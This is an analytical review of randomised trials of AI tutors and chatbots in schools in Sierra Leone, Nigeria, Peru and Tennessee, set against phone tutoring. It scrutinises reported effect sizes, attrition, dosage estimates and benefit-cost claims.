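In the schools outside the network, the researchers assigned Rori to classes instead of whole schools. The sixth grade in one school might have Rori while the sixth grade in another served as its comparison. Every school could therefore get some phones, but students with and without Rori were in the same building. According to the analysis plan in the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers anticipated that a child in a comparison class might have a sibling in a Rori class, and they planned to ask families how their children used phones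 for schoolwork. They intended to collect the school phones after each session, but Rori is free to anyone with WhatsApp, so a student could also have used it at home.

No learning results from the pilot appear to be public. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*, a summary of the next trial, states that the pilot "demonstrated feasibility" and taught the team about contamination, which occurs when students in the comparison group also get the programme. It does not report how many students did so, how often sessions took place or whether scores improved. In Fischer's interview, published in April 2025 during the planned pilot period, Horne-Robinson named two practical problems still to solve: letting many students share a phone and fitting enough sessions into the school timetable.

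The larger trial is to include 45 schools and about 8,100 students, again with an hour of Rori a week. It will assign classes rather than schools, which gives more precise results for the same number of students but makes it harder to keep students in comparison classes from using Rori. If they do use it, the measured effect will be smaller than the true one. J-PAL lists the project under a September 2025 funding round and has published no results. So far, the evidence that Rori raises test scores comes from its developer's own schools.

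### Rori without a supervisor

Rising Academies has reached more than 150,000 students, most of whom were not in the trial. The best public data on use at home cover 2,508 people, mostly in Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, who practised between January and April 2024. Most were between 10 and 30 years old, so many were probably not schoolchildren. They sent about 53,000 responses in the lessons that Henkel and colleagues studied, or 21 each on average. That is enough for about two lessons in four months, although they may also have practised other topics and grade levels that the data leave out.

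These users answered at least 80 percent of the questions correctly in 48 percent of lessons. That could mean they were learning, already knew the material or had help from someone nearby. Nobody gave them a test without Rori, so it is unclear which of these explains the scores.

Levonian and Henkel provide a rough comparison of supervised and unsupervised use. In study hall, 109 students who tried the conversation about learning finished 59.5 percent of the conversations they started, compared with 38.9 percent among 8,168 people who used Rori outside school. The groups differed in other ways, and finishing a short conversation is not the same as finishing mathematics practice, but the gap is consistent with the low voluntary use behind the five percent problem.

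Staff cannot read every conversation with thousands of people at home, so Rising Academies added an automatic filter for abusive, sexual or dangerous messages. If a message suggests a serious risk, such as self-harm, Rori ends the conversation and alerts staff by email. In the first two and a half months of home use, the filter flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 student messages, and GPT-3.5 produced nothing that the researchers found objectionable. But it ignored the problem or replied evasively in 3 of 40 conversations where a student's unflagged message called for caution or correction.

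Unsupervised students can also choose work that teaches them little. Rori originally let students choose their topics, in the hope that they would pick what interested them. Horne-Robinson found that many felt overwhelmed, and that some practised topics far too easy for them because they liked "getting quick hits of affirmation". Such a student would appear to be doing well in the usage records, with many finished exercises and few mistakes. The team has since begun limiting the choice of topics and guiding students towards lessons at their level.

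## An after-school chatbot programme in Nigeria

Students who use Rori mostly work through lessons that people wrote in advance. In Benin City, in southern Nigeria, the World Bank ran a programme in which secondary students practised English by conversing with Microsoft Copilot, a free general chatbot that ran on GPT-4. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports that after six weeks these students scored 0.31 SD higher than students who had lost a lottery for places, on a test that covered English, knowledge of AI, and digital skills. The gain in English alone was 0.24 SD. The Bank has described the overall gain as nearly two years of learning and ranks the programme among the most cost-effective in education.

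### Twelve sessions with Copilot

The programme ran from 3 June to 11 July 2024 in nine public schools that had computer labs. It was open to students in the first year of senior secondary school, who are usually about 15. They could attend two 90-minute after-school sessions a week, for a total of 18 hours. A typical session had about 30 students, working in pairs at shared computers.

In the first session, teachers introduced Copilot and warned students that it could invent facts and that they could rely on it too much. Each later session covered one topic from the English curriculum, matched to regular lessons. The teacher started the session with a prompt from the programme's guide, pairs of students then chatted freely with Copilot, and the class ended by discussing what they had learned. Teachers had three days of training. They walked around to keep students on task but did not teach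 the topic.

The prompts instructed Copilot to tutor students with quizzes and examples that used familiar Nigerian names and customs, instead of just giving answers. Unlike students with the Turkish tutor, those in Benin City entered these instructions themselves and could type anything afterwards. If a pair asked for a finished answer, only the teacher could stop them. Monitors recorded attendance, power cuts and the state of the internet connection, but De Simone and colleagues did not analyse the conversations, so nobody knows how often students took shortcuts.

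### Who took the final test

About half of the eligible students volunteered. The researchers used a lottery to assign 657 of them to the programme and 671 to a control group, which continued with ordinary lessons. Volunteers had done slightly better than their classmates in the first-term exam and slightly worse in the second, so they do not seem to have been unusually strong students.

Only 422 students (64 percent) in the programme group and 337 (50 percent) in the control group took the final test. The main analysis covers only the 654 students, about half of those in the lottery, who took the test and also had marks from the second-term exam.

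Uneven dropout matters here as it did in Ghana, but in Benin City the control group lost more students. If the programme kept strong students who would otherwise have missed the test, its estimated effect is too large. De Simone and colleagues estimate that correcting for this could lower the English effect only to 0.20 SD. When they instead give more weight to students who resemble the missing ones, the estimate is 0.19 SD.

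The main analysis includes 52 percent of the programme group and 46 percent of the control group. A harsher calculation would assume that the additional students in the programme group were all its highest scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, removing them would lower the group's average by about 0.2 SD and leave almost no gain in English. That assumption is unlikely to hold, but De Simone and colleagues do not report how many students their own calculation removed, so it is hard to see why their range is so narrow.

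The result also depends heavily on one large school, Idia College. Without it, the estimated effect falls from 0.31 SD to 0.16 SD and is only borderline statistically significant. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample. A smaller sample makes an estimate less certain, but it does not usually halve it. To raise the average that much, students at Idia must have gained roughly 0.6 or 0.7 SD. Something about that school may have made the programme work unusually well, and a ministry would want to know what.

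### A test that included AI

Students took the final test on 11 and 12 July, as the sessions ended. It was a multiple-choice test on paper, so they could not use Copilot. Most of the questions were on English, and the rest were on AI and basic digital concepts. The table shows the effect of winning a place in the programme.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Total score, weighted by difficulty | 0.31 SD |
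| AI knowledge | 0.31 SD |
| English | 0.24 SD |
| Digital skills | 0.14 SD |
| Regular school exam in English | 0.21 SD |

Questions about AI favour the programme's students because they had used a chatbot for six weeks and had a handbook session on its risks, while the control group had no lessons on AI. Knowing about AI may be useful, but higher scores on these questions do not show that a chatbot can teach English.

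The total is also larger than most of its parts for a statistical reason. As with the Chinese students' average marks, totals are less spread out than scores on a single part. If a programme raises scores by *d* standard deviations on each of two equal parts, and *r* is the correlation between the parts, its effect on the total is:

effect on total = d ÷ √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

If students gain 0.25 SD on each of two parts of a test, and scores on the parts have a correlation of 0.5, the effect on the total score is 0.29 SD, which is larger than the gain on either part. The calculation is valid, but it makes the effect on a composite test look larger than effects on the single-subject tests in other trials.

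The World Bank's blog post on the results, *From chalkboards to chatbots*, bases its headline of "nearly two years of typical learning" on the total. By the same method, the English effect converts to about one and a half years. The post also reports that the programme outperformed 80 percent of education trials in developing countries, but De Simone and colleagues place it near the 70th percentile on language outcomes alone.

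The regular school exam is stronger evidence, because the schools set it and it covered more than the programme's topics. Students in the programme scored 0.21 SD higher on it. Weighting the results to account for missing students reduces the gain to 0.13 SD, which is still statistically significant. Mindspark produced no such gain, but the Benin City sessions followed the curriculum for the students' grade. This helps students pass their next exam but may leave behind those who missed earlier material.

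### Which students gained most

Students with better marks before the programme gained more. On the full test, students one standard deviation above average in the second-term exam gained about 0.46 SD, compared with 0.16 SD for those one standard deviation below. On an index of household wealth and parents' education, students one point above average gained about 0.42 SD, compared with 0.19 SD for those one point below. De Simone and colleagues suggest that poorer students had to spend time getting used to a computer, since many had rarely used one.

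The programme therefore seems to have helped weaker and poorer students while widening the gap between them and their classmates. Open conversation may suit students who can already read well and ask precise questions, whereas weak students need less of these skills to use adaptive practice software.

The blog post also says that the programme benefited all students and that girls, who had started behind boys, gained even more. The estimated effect is about 0.38 SD for girls but slightly below zero for boys. Fewer than a quarter of the students were boys, so the true effect on them could range from a substantial loss to a gain of about 0.3 SD. De Simone and colleagues caution that a girls-only school with low earlier marks influenced the comparison. The apparent difference between girls and boys may therefore be a difference between schools.

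### Attendance and lasting gains

Flooding, teacher strikes and after-school jobs kept many students away, and those in the programme attended about 72 percent of sessions on average. De Simone and colleagues estimate that each session attended added about 0.03 SD to the total score. According to the blog post, the benefits "did not taper off as the program progressed", and a longer programme might produce larger gains.

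The trial provides little support for this. Students took the test only once, at the end, so nobody measured how much they learned in June compared with July. The estimate per session comes mainly from dividing the effect of winning the lottery by the number of sessions that winners attended. This method produces an average, so it counts every session equally.

The researchers also compared students who attended more sessions with those who attended fewer. Gains rose roughly in a straight line with attendance, and a curve did not fit the data significantly better. But the margin of error is wide enough to include a curve that flattens completely by the twelfth session. The lottery decided only who could attend, so the number of sessions each student attended was not random. Wealthier students and those with better earlier marks attended more, and students who missed sessions to work probably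 had less time to study too.

De Simone and colleagues nevertheless extrapolate the linear trend to a whole school year. At 0.031 SD per session, 72 sessions would add 2.23 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to above nearly 99 percent of classmates. They predict a gain of 1.55 SD even at the attendance they observed. Mindspark added about 0.2 SD in Rajasthan over 18 months, so six weeks of data are not enough to support a forecast many times larger.

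None of this shows whether students remembered what they had learned. A gain that grows steadily for six weeks can still disappear by the next term. If the English gain of 0.24 SD faded at the rate Muralidharan and Singh estimated for Mindspark, it would be about 0.14 to 0.17 SD a year later, though that rate may not apply to English in Nigeria.

The Bank's blog post lists long-term effects among the open questions. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) released their data and code in *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*, so anyone can check the calculations, and another team at the Bank verified that the code reproduces the results. The data end in July 2024, so they cannot be used to tell whether students retained what they learned.

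### Extra lessons and more adults

Students in the programme had up to 18 more hours of supervised English than the control group, so the trial has the same problem as the one in Ghana. The programme had one tutor or monitor for every 12 students, counting back-up staff, which is a lot of staff for a country where teachers are scarce.

De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with teachers explains the results by itself, because human tutoring usually has small effects unless it is one-on-one or in small groups, and each session had about 30 students. They credit the combination of chatbot, prompts and teachers. Some control students also attended sessions because teachers were unwilling to turn them away, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

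These arguments are reasonable, but they do not show what Copilot added. De Simone and colleagues suggest that a future trial include a group that teachers tutor one-on-one without technology.

Adult help does not always add to the gains from software. *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms* (Lopez and Pineda, 2026) compared classes in the Dominican Republic that used adaptive software with classes that had both the software and small-group tutoring. The tutoring produced no detectable further gain, and students who received it used the software less. Adult help and software can compete for the same time, which an after-school programme avoids by adding hours.

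### The benefit-cost ratio

The pilot cost $31,669, or about $48 for each of the 657 students offered a place. Almost a third of that went on writing the materials, an expense that would not recur in full. De Simone and colleagues also give a marginal cost of $9 per student, but they do not show how they calculated it, and their budget puts the average variable cost at $27. The budget leaves out electricity and school buildings. Copilot was free, so the estimate also depends on Microsoft keeping it free.

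The published benefit-cost ratio is between 161 and 260, which means that every dollar spent would raise students' future earnings by $161 to $260 in today's money. De Simone and colleagues arrive at it in four steps:

1. They convert the English gain of 0.24 SD into 14 percent higher wages, using the relationship between skills and pay in Kenya because they have no Nigerian figure.
2. They apply the 14 percent to an average worker's income, which gives $392 or $630 a year, depending on how much of national income they count as earnings from work.
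3. They assume that students start work at 20 and earn the extra amount for 40 years. Discounting future income by 3 percent a year gives a present value of $7,767 to $12,517.
4. They divide by the $48 cost.

The step from test scores to wages assumes that a gain measured on the last day of a six-week programme lasts in full until the student is 60. It also implies that one standard deviation of English skill raises pay by nearly 60 percent. This figure, like the conversion to years of schooling, may be too high for students in a single grade if it comes from data on adults.

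The ratio also mixes two kinds of dollars. The $392 and $630 match an income per head of $6,020 in purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for Nigeria's lower prices, while the costs are in ordinary US dollars at the market rate of 1,400 naira. The same Nigerian salary comes to far more purchasing-power dollars than market dollars, so dividing the $392 or $630 by the costs inflates the ratio.

The next table shows how much these choices matter. The adjusted figures are illustrative, based on the assumptions that a dollar buys three times as much in Nigeria as in the United States and that students lose a third of the gain each year from age 15 until they start work at 20.

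| Assumptions | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|
| As published | $161 to $260 |
| Benefits and costs in the same kind of dollar | $54 to $87 |
| Gain fades by a third a year until age 20 | $21 to $34 |
| Both changes | $7 to $11 |

Even $7 would be an excellent return, comparable to the best of the American tutoring programmes that De Simone and colleagues cite, which have ratios from 2.4 to 8. The fading scenario may also be too pessimistic, because a gain that fades can still help a student pass an exam and stay in school. But if the true English effect is 0.1 SD, or if it disappears within months, the return is much lower still. De Simone and colleagues advise using such ratios to rank programmes, not as precise values.

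The programme's value on the other measure, learning-adjusted years of schooling, also depends on how long the effect lasts, which nobody has measured. If it lasts one year, the programme is worth 0.3 of a high-quality school year per student. If it lasts for the three years of schooling the students have left, the programme is worth 0.9.

### Tutoring by telephone

A ministry with $48 per student could also pay people to teach. *Mobile education builds resilience during shocks in five countries* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of tutoring by ordinary phone call in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda between December 2020 and July 2022. The trials involved 16,936 households with primary-school children. A teacher or trained tutor called each child for about 20 minutes a week, usually for eight weeks, and chose arithmetic problems to suit the child's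 level. Families also received weekly text messages, and the programme used neither AI nor an internet connection.

| | Copilot in Benin City | Telephone tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching offered | 18 hours | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Subject | English | Arithmetic |
| Schools at the time | Open | Closed for all or part of the programme |
| Time of final test | As the sessions ended | A few months after the calls ended |
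| Average effect | 0.24 SD | 0.32 SD |
| Cost per student | $48 | $11 |
| Learning-adjusted years per $100 | 0.6 to 1.9 | 3.6 |

The telephone trials used a delayed test, so their result shows that children still remembered some of what they had learned. In other respects, the comparison is less favourable to the calls than the table suggests. The final test mainly covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the skills the tutors taught, and a narrow test can overstate a programme's effect as much as a composite can. The calls did have some wider benefit, as the share of children who could solve a fractions problem, which the tutors had not taught, rose by 6 percentage points. Interviewers tested the children by telephone and asked them to explain their answers, to make sure that nobody was helping. About a quarter of the families chosen for the final survey did not respond.

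School closures probably account for much of the effect. J-PAL's *Phone-Based Tutoring to Support Learning during School Closures* reports gains of 0.89 SD in Uganda and 0.45 SD in the Philippines, where schools stayed closed throughout the programme and children without the calls had very little teaching. In Uganda, the share of fourth-graders without calls who could divide fell from about 17 percent to 10 percent, while 48 percent of those with calls could divide by the end. Effects were smaller in the other three countries. Weekly calls add less when children are in school every day, and teachers then have less time to make them.

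Angrist and colleagues also credit better matching of problems to children. Tutors chose the right level for 51 percent of children in Nepal and 82 percent in Uganda, one of the last trials. But Uganda had some of the longest school closures, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

Calls without this matching have failed. *Live tutoring calls did not improve learning during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial with 4,399 primary-school pupils in Sierra Leone. Rising Academies, the network behind Rori, organised the calls, in which teachers followed a script to review the latest educational radio lesson. The calls had no effect on mathematics or language scores. Teachers made only about half of the planned calls, and a third of the children who were offered them never listened to the radio lessons. Crawfurd and colleagues note that successful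 telephone trials had asked families to opt in, while theirs tried to reach every child. The Copilot programme also included only volunteers, although there was little sign in the Sierra Leone trial that motivated families benefited more.

In Nepal and the Philippines, government teachers did at least as well as tutors from charities. This matters for a ministry because programmes often lose their effect when a government takes them over. The Indian state of Karnataka has committed to extending the calls to more than a million students through its own teachers. The Copilot programme has had no comparable test outside the Bank's pilot, in which the organisation that designed the programme also evaluated it.

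Cost per unit of learning can also mislead when the effects are small. In the same trials, text messages alone added only 0.08 SD on average, with detectable gains in just two countries. But they were so cheap that Angrist and colleagues estimated that they produced 41 learning-adjusted years per $100, more than ten times the figure for calls. A ministry that chose by this ratio alone would send text messages, and most of its students would gain very little.

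### A mathematics tutor in Lima

The Bank has since built a tutor that addresses several weaknesses of the Nigerian programme. In March 2026 it introduced an AI mathematics tutor, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, and an AI career coach for students in the last year of secondary school in Lima, Peru. According to the World Bank's *Eligiendo Mi Camino*, the tutor diagnoses a student's errors with questions from a set of about 4,000, then discusses those errors with the student through questions and hints. Students use it for two hours a week during ordinary mathematics lessons, so the programme needs no extra teaching time. Their regular teacher supervises and can follow their progress on a dashboard.

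Lopez, Molina and Reyes (2026), in *The Personalization Trap*, registered a trial to test whether the tutor produces lasting skills or dependence. They worry that a helpful tutor does too much of the student's thinking by recording what the student studied last week, identifying what went wrong and determining when the student has mastered a topic. A student may then improve while using the tutor without learning to do any of this alone.

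The plan was to assign 110 schools, with about 6,600 students, to three groups by lottery. Students in 44 schools would use the standard tutor, students in another 44 would use a version that makes them do more of the work themselves from the fifth week, and the remaining 22 schools would continue as usual. Each session on the modified version starts with three problems from the previous session, without hints. When students make a mistake, they have to guess the type of error before they see a worked solution, then describe the error in their own words. After three correct answers in a row on a topic, they have to find the error in an incorrect solution.

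The comparison between the two versions is the more informative part of the trial, because both groups have the same content, hours and career coach. The schools without the tutor also have no career coach, so a difference between them and the other schools could come from either product.

Students were to take a test without AI midway through the programme. Some weeks after the programme ended in July, they were to take another, with unfamiliar types of problem. A third test was due in November or December 2026, four to five months after students stopped using the tutor. If the modified version works as intended, students who used it might do no better during the programme but might have kept more of their gains by December.

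No test results appear to be public. The World Bank reported in July 2026 that the tutor and the coach had reached 85 schools and about 4,500 students. It listed these figures under "Results" with a quotation from a student who had caught up in mathematics, but described the effect on learning as the central open question. The Bank was already extending the work, with career coaching in Ecuador and AI tutoring in El Salvador.

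## Gemini in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone

In late 2025, classes in 12 schools in Sierra Leone spent about half of their mathematics periods using Gemini, Google's AI model, in Guided Learning mode, which asks questions and gives hints instead of finished answers. Google's LearnLM team, which trains models to teach, ran the trial with Fab AI, an education-technology organisation. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports that after eight weeks these classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than classes with ordinary lessons. Stronger students gained most, and seventh-graders gained nothing. The researchers did not test the students again later.

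### Half of the week's lessons

The trial took place in government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 classes. Within each school and grade, a lottery determined which classes would use Gemini. Students in grades 7 and 8 have four mathematics periods a week, and the researchers asked teachers to use Gemini in two of them, for a total of 12 hours.

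These periods replaced ordinary lessons, so the trial mostly avoids the problem of extra teaching time that complicates the results from Ghana and Benin City. Gemini classes averaged about 15 hours, but some had more than the 24 hours of mathematics in an eight-week timetable, so those classes probably had extra mathematics. One teacher of a comparison class also described organising extra lessons outside school hours, which would have narrowed the gap between the Gemini and comparison classes.

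In each Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it with Gemini in pairs, the class discussed what they had learned, and the teacher summed up. In each pair, one student typed while the other took notes and helped think through the questions, and they swapped roles the next lesson. Teachers wrote the opening prompts for students to type. The researchers set up the accounts to run only in Guided Learning mode, so students could not switch off the guardrails.

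Besides the software, the project supplied classes with tablets or computers and gave every teacher, including those with comparison classes, a day of training. It also stationed a field monitor at each school for the whole trial to charge devices, fix faults and record cancelled lessons. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), the trial's registration, also describes a plan for field staff to help teachers deliver lessons. But according to the final report, the monitors generally stayed outside the classroom unless something broke.

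Even with this help, nine teachers named internet or power failures as an obstacle. Only 6 percent of Sierra Leone's schools have electricity and 1 percent have internet access, according to an article for the education research programme GPE KIX by EducAid, the charity that ran the Gemini programme locally. Most schools would therefore need similar support, but the researchers do not estimate what the support in this programme cost.

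### The average gain

Oxford MeasurEd, an outside testing company, wrote the mathematics tests. Students took them on paper, without Gemini, before and after the programme. Half the questions covered the term's topics, and the rest covered other material from grades 7 and 8 and earlier years.

The company scored the tests with item response theory, which places students and questions on one scale so that a harder final test doesn't look like a loss of skill. The trial's original *Analysis Plan (AEA Attachment)* gives this formula for multiple-choice questions:

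chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's skill, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing right. If c is 0.25 and a is 1, a student whose skill equals the difficulty has a 62.5 percent chance of answering correctly, and a student one unit above it has about an 80 percent chance.

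The gain of 0.258 SD is the effect of being assigned to the Gemini group, estimated from the 1,423 students who took both tests. Its confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488 SD, or from almost nothing to a very large gain. At this trial's level of precision, an estimate must be about 0.23 SD or more to be statistically significant. Significant results from such trials tend to overstate the true effect, because smaller estimates would not have passed the threshold.

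In *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, Ogando Portela, Valdés Aspillaga and Khawar committed to two main estimates before seeing the final scores. In their later analysis plan, they wrote that they would interpret the two together. The first is the headline result of 0.258 SD, which adjusts for starting scores. The second, 0.216 SD, is not statistically significant and appears only in the appendix. It covers all 1,637 students who took the final test, including those who joined during the term, and does not adjust for starting scores. The adjustment is reasonable because the comparison classes had started slightly ahead, but the evidence for a gain is still weaker than the headline result suggests.

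Dropout is a much smaller concern here than in Ghana or Benin City. Of the students who took the first test, 93 percent in the Gemini classes and 91 percent in the comparison classes took the last one. Even if the extra students retained in the Gemini classes were all those classes' highest scorers, correcting for this would lower the effect by only about 0.07 SD.

Some of Gemini's benefits may have reached the comparison classes. Many teachers taught both kinds of class, and 13 described using Gemini to prepare lessons. Two said that teachers of Gemini and comparison classes worked closely together. If this improved the comparison lessons, the study underestimates Gemini's effect. But pair work and class discussion might have raised scores without any AI, and the researchers describe the teachers' part as equally essential.

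*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. That range comes from Evans and Yuan's conversion and has the same weaknesses. The trial's comparison classes improved by only 0.007 SD over the term, which is indistinguishable from zero. The Gemini classes clearly improved more, but expressing their gain as a multiple of such slow progress shows little about how much mathematics they learned.

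### Two estimates for twelve hours

Sixty-nine percent of students in the Gemini classes attended at least 12 hours of Gemini lessons. The researchers estimate that doing so raised scores by 0.380 SD. They also estimate a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, or 0.19 SD for 12 hours. That is about half the first estimate, although both come from the same 0.258 SD gain.

The larger figure is roughly the assignment effect divided by the share of students who reached the threshold:

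0.258 ÷ 0.69 = 0.37 SD

This calculation credits the whole gain to students with 12 hours or more. It is correct only if all other students gained nothing, even those with 11 hours and 50 minutes. The hourly figure instead comes from dividing the gain by the average time. With an average of 15 hours, this gives 0.258 ÷ 15, or about 0.017 SD per hour, close to the published 0.016. This assumes that every hour adds the same gain, which is also a simplification but a more believable one.

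An invented example shows how the larger figure, 0.38 SD, can mislead. Suppose the 31 percent of students below the threshold averaged 8 hours and the rest averaged 18, for an average of about 15. At 0.017 SD an hour, the lighter users would gain 0.14 SD and the heavier users 0.31 SD, averaging about 0.26 SD, as in the trial. But a student who attended for 12 hours would gain only about 0.2 SD. A ministry planning a 12-hour programme should expect a gain closer to 0.2 SD than to 0.38 SD.

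The researchers also write that students benefited more the more they used Guided Learning. As in Benin City, the trial cannot show this, because the lottery did not determine how many hours students used it and the hourly estimate is only an average.

Neither analysis plan includes a 12-hour threshold. One defines the dose as the share of lessons attended, and the other as hours attended. Yet according to Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*, students who reached the recommended use "saw even bigger gains", which implies that their gains were measured separately. Google also writes that students improved in fractions, exponents and prime numbers. The researchers had planned to estimate effects for different areas of mathematics, but dropped that analysis because the test had too few questions on each.

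### Which students gained

The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional standard deviation of initial mathematics skill. An average student gained about 0.25 SD, compared with about 0.45 SD for a student who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.05 SD for a student who started one below. Stronger students also gained more from the Copilot programme in Benin City, but weak and strong students gained about equally from Mindspark in Delhi.

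One likely reason is that each Gemini class worked on a single topic from its own grade's curriculum, using opening prompts from the teacher. A student who had missed earlier material therefore got help with problems that were still too hard. One teacher reported that some students didn't know their multiplication tables. Mindspark would have moved such students back to easier exercises. In de Barros and Ganimian's experiment, this helped only the students who were furthest behind.

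The researchers suspect that motivation, digital skills and reading were the main barriers. Eleven of the 16 to 20 teachers in their focus groups mentioned trouble with reading and writing. Some students miscopied questions from the board, and some struggled to read Gemini's long replies. However, students with low reading scores at the start gained about as much as the others. Working in pairs may explain this, because one student could read for both. Nine teachers said they paired stronger students with weaker ones.

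The largest difference, reported only in the appendix, was between grades. Eighth-graders in the Gemini classes gained about 0.35 SD, while seventh-graders scored 0.08 SD lower than their comparison classes. The seventh-grade difference is statistically significant, but it comes from only 16 classes, too few for a reliable margin of error, so it is safer to conclude that seventh-graders did not benefit than that Gemini harmed them.

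These two patterns may have the same cause. Both grades took the same test, and eighth-graders probably started with higher scores. If Gemini worked better in grade 8 for a reason unrelated to starting scores, it would also seem to work better for students with high starting scores. The researchers did not estimate the two differences together. The cause matters to a ministry because easier material might help weak students but would not fix a problem specific to grade 7. Both analysis plans included the comparison between grades, but neither included the comparison by starting mathematics score.

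The effect did not differ detectably by gender or age. Girls finished 0.27 SD behind boys who had started with similar scores, and the trial provides no clear evidence that Gemini narrowed that gap.

### What students asked Gemini

Students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages in 7,421 conversations. The researchers used a smaller Gemini model to classify them. It labelled 76.4 percent of the tutor's messages as scaffolding questions, which lead a student towards the next step, and 2.1 percent as direct solutions. Weighted by length, the aim was to build skill or understanding in 91.4 percent of conversations and to get an answer in 5.0 percent. These figures suggest that the guardrails worked as Google intended.

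Conversations aimed at getting an answer fell from 25 percent in the first week to 6 percent in the last (10 percent according to Ghahramani). In the announcement, Ghahramani takes the drop as proof that students wanted to understand the method, but they may just have found that asking for the answer didn't work. Teachers also wrote the opening prompts, which could make a conversation look like an attempt to learn.

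Students typed less than the 15 hours of use might suggest. If they sent half of the messages, each pair sent about 130 over the programme, or roughly nine per hour of lessons. The hours came from attendance records, so they include the teacher's introduction and the class discussion. Many students were also new to typing on a tablet.

Students shared devices in pairs, and different pairs used the same device, so the researchers could not link conversations to individual test scores or tell whether students who received more scaffolding questions learned more. In the Turkish experiment, students whose tutor gave hints did no better on the exam than those with textbooks. A low share of direct solutions is therefore a good sign about the tutor's behaviour but weak evidence that students learned.

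### High uptake as a success in itself

The researchers expected low use because voluntary take-up of new educational tools often stays near five percent. They write that the 69 percent figure and the extra hours some teachers chose "carry just as much promise" as the gain in test scores. Ghahramani also contrasts the 69 percent with this five percent figure.

That contrast is misleading because the five percent figure comes from schools that had only made a product available. In Port Loko, Gemini was on the timetable, the teacher led the lesson and a monitor kept the devices running, so the 69 percent mainly reflects whether lessons took place and students came to school. Average attendance at the after-school sessions in Benin City was 72 percent.

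Running the lessons reliably was still an achievement in schools with poor connections. The extra hours are better evidence of enthusiasm than the 69 percent, because teachers chose them. Teachers in every focus group described excited students, some of whom rushed to class. But the program lasted only eight weeks, so much of this enthusiasm could be novelty. Two teachers also said the Gemini lessons had disrupted the planned curriculum.

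Valuing uptake as much as learning causes problems when the two diverge, as they may have in grade 7. Nine of the 24 Gemini classes were in that grade. If their attendance was similar to that of the other classes, uptake was high but learning did not improve. The published results do not include attendance by grade, so this cannot be checked.

### Two years with Khanmigo in Tennessee

The trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, shows how little students may talk to a tutor when conversation is optional. In the trial, described in *One Click Away* by Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low, a lottery chose one or two of the three grades in each school to use Khan Academy in their remedial sessions, with Khanmigo available in one click. Most of the comparison grades also had practice software, but without a conversational AI tutor.

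Students in the chosen grades practised for about 30 minutes a week. They gained an average of 0.06 SD a year. Nearly all of the gain came in the second year, when they practised more, but the difference between the years was not statistically significant.

| | Gemini in Sierra Leone | Khanmigo in Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years |
| Average time | 15 hours of lessons | 10.8 hours of practice in the second year |
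| Ordinary alternative | Usual mathematics lessons | Remedial teaching, often with software |
| Assignment effect | 0.258 SD | 0.084 SD in the second year |
| Estimated effect per hour | 0.016 SD | 0.008 SD in the second year |
| Extra effect per SD of starting score | 0.195 SD | 0.013 SD, not significant |

The effect per hour looks twice as large in Sierra Leone as in Tennessee, but one trial counted hours by attendance and the other by activity on the platform. The Tennessee trial also compared the tutor with a better alternative. Many of its comparison students used adaptive software, while those in Port Loko made no measurable progress in ordinary lessons. The larger effect therefore does not show that Gemini is a better tutor than Khanmigo.

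Khan Academy without an AI tutor seems to produce similar gains to those in Tennessee. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier study of the same platform and test, which estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.0086 SD in the most efficient classrooms. Their own estimate over both years is 0.0072 SD per hour. The earlier study also found that weaker students gained less per hour, so this result is fairly good for a remedial programme. Khanmigo may have contributed, as may the regular, supervised sessions, but the trial cannot isolate the tutor's effect because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

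Students' chat records suggest that Khanmigo played a small part. Although 96 percent of students tried it, the median student sent it a message on only a third of practice days and in 17 percent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Of these messages, 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Some of the rest were off topic, such as requests for jokes or for an essay on the history of pizza.

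In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening the chat window by default, but the share of sessions in which students sent messages did not detectably change. Over the second school year, students sent about 170 messages each during exercises. A pair in Sierra Leone sent about 130 in eight weeks, probably because the teacher made conversation with Gemini the main activity of the lesson.

Among students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week had higher test scores at the end of term. Once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for skills mastered, students who chatted more did not score higher. Students chose how much to chat and practise, so the comparison does not establish cause. Even so, a developer who judged Khanmigo by the number of chats would have been using a measure with no clear link to achievement.

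Khanmigo's licence costs about $15 per student a year, and the schools already had staff for the sessions, so even a small gain is worthwhile for a similar district. A school without devices, internet access or remedial staff would have to pay for those too.

### Whether the gains last

Neither trial shows that students kept what they had learned. In Tennessee, students who took part in the programme in the first year were 0.005 SD ahead the following autumn. Their first-year gain was only 0.02 SD, so the trial was too imprecise to detect whether any of it remained.

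The AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists 10 December 2025 as the end of data collection for the Sierra Leone trial, within a week of the last Gemini lessons. The trial had no delayed test. Its registry entry lists no public data or analysis code, although Ogando Portela and colleagues had promised to publish the code.

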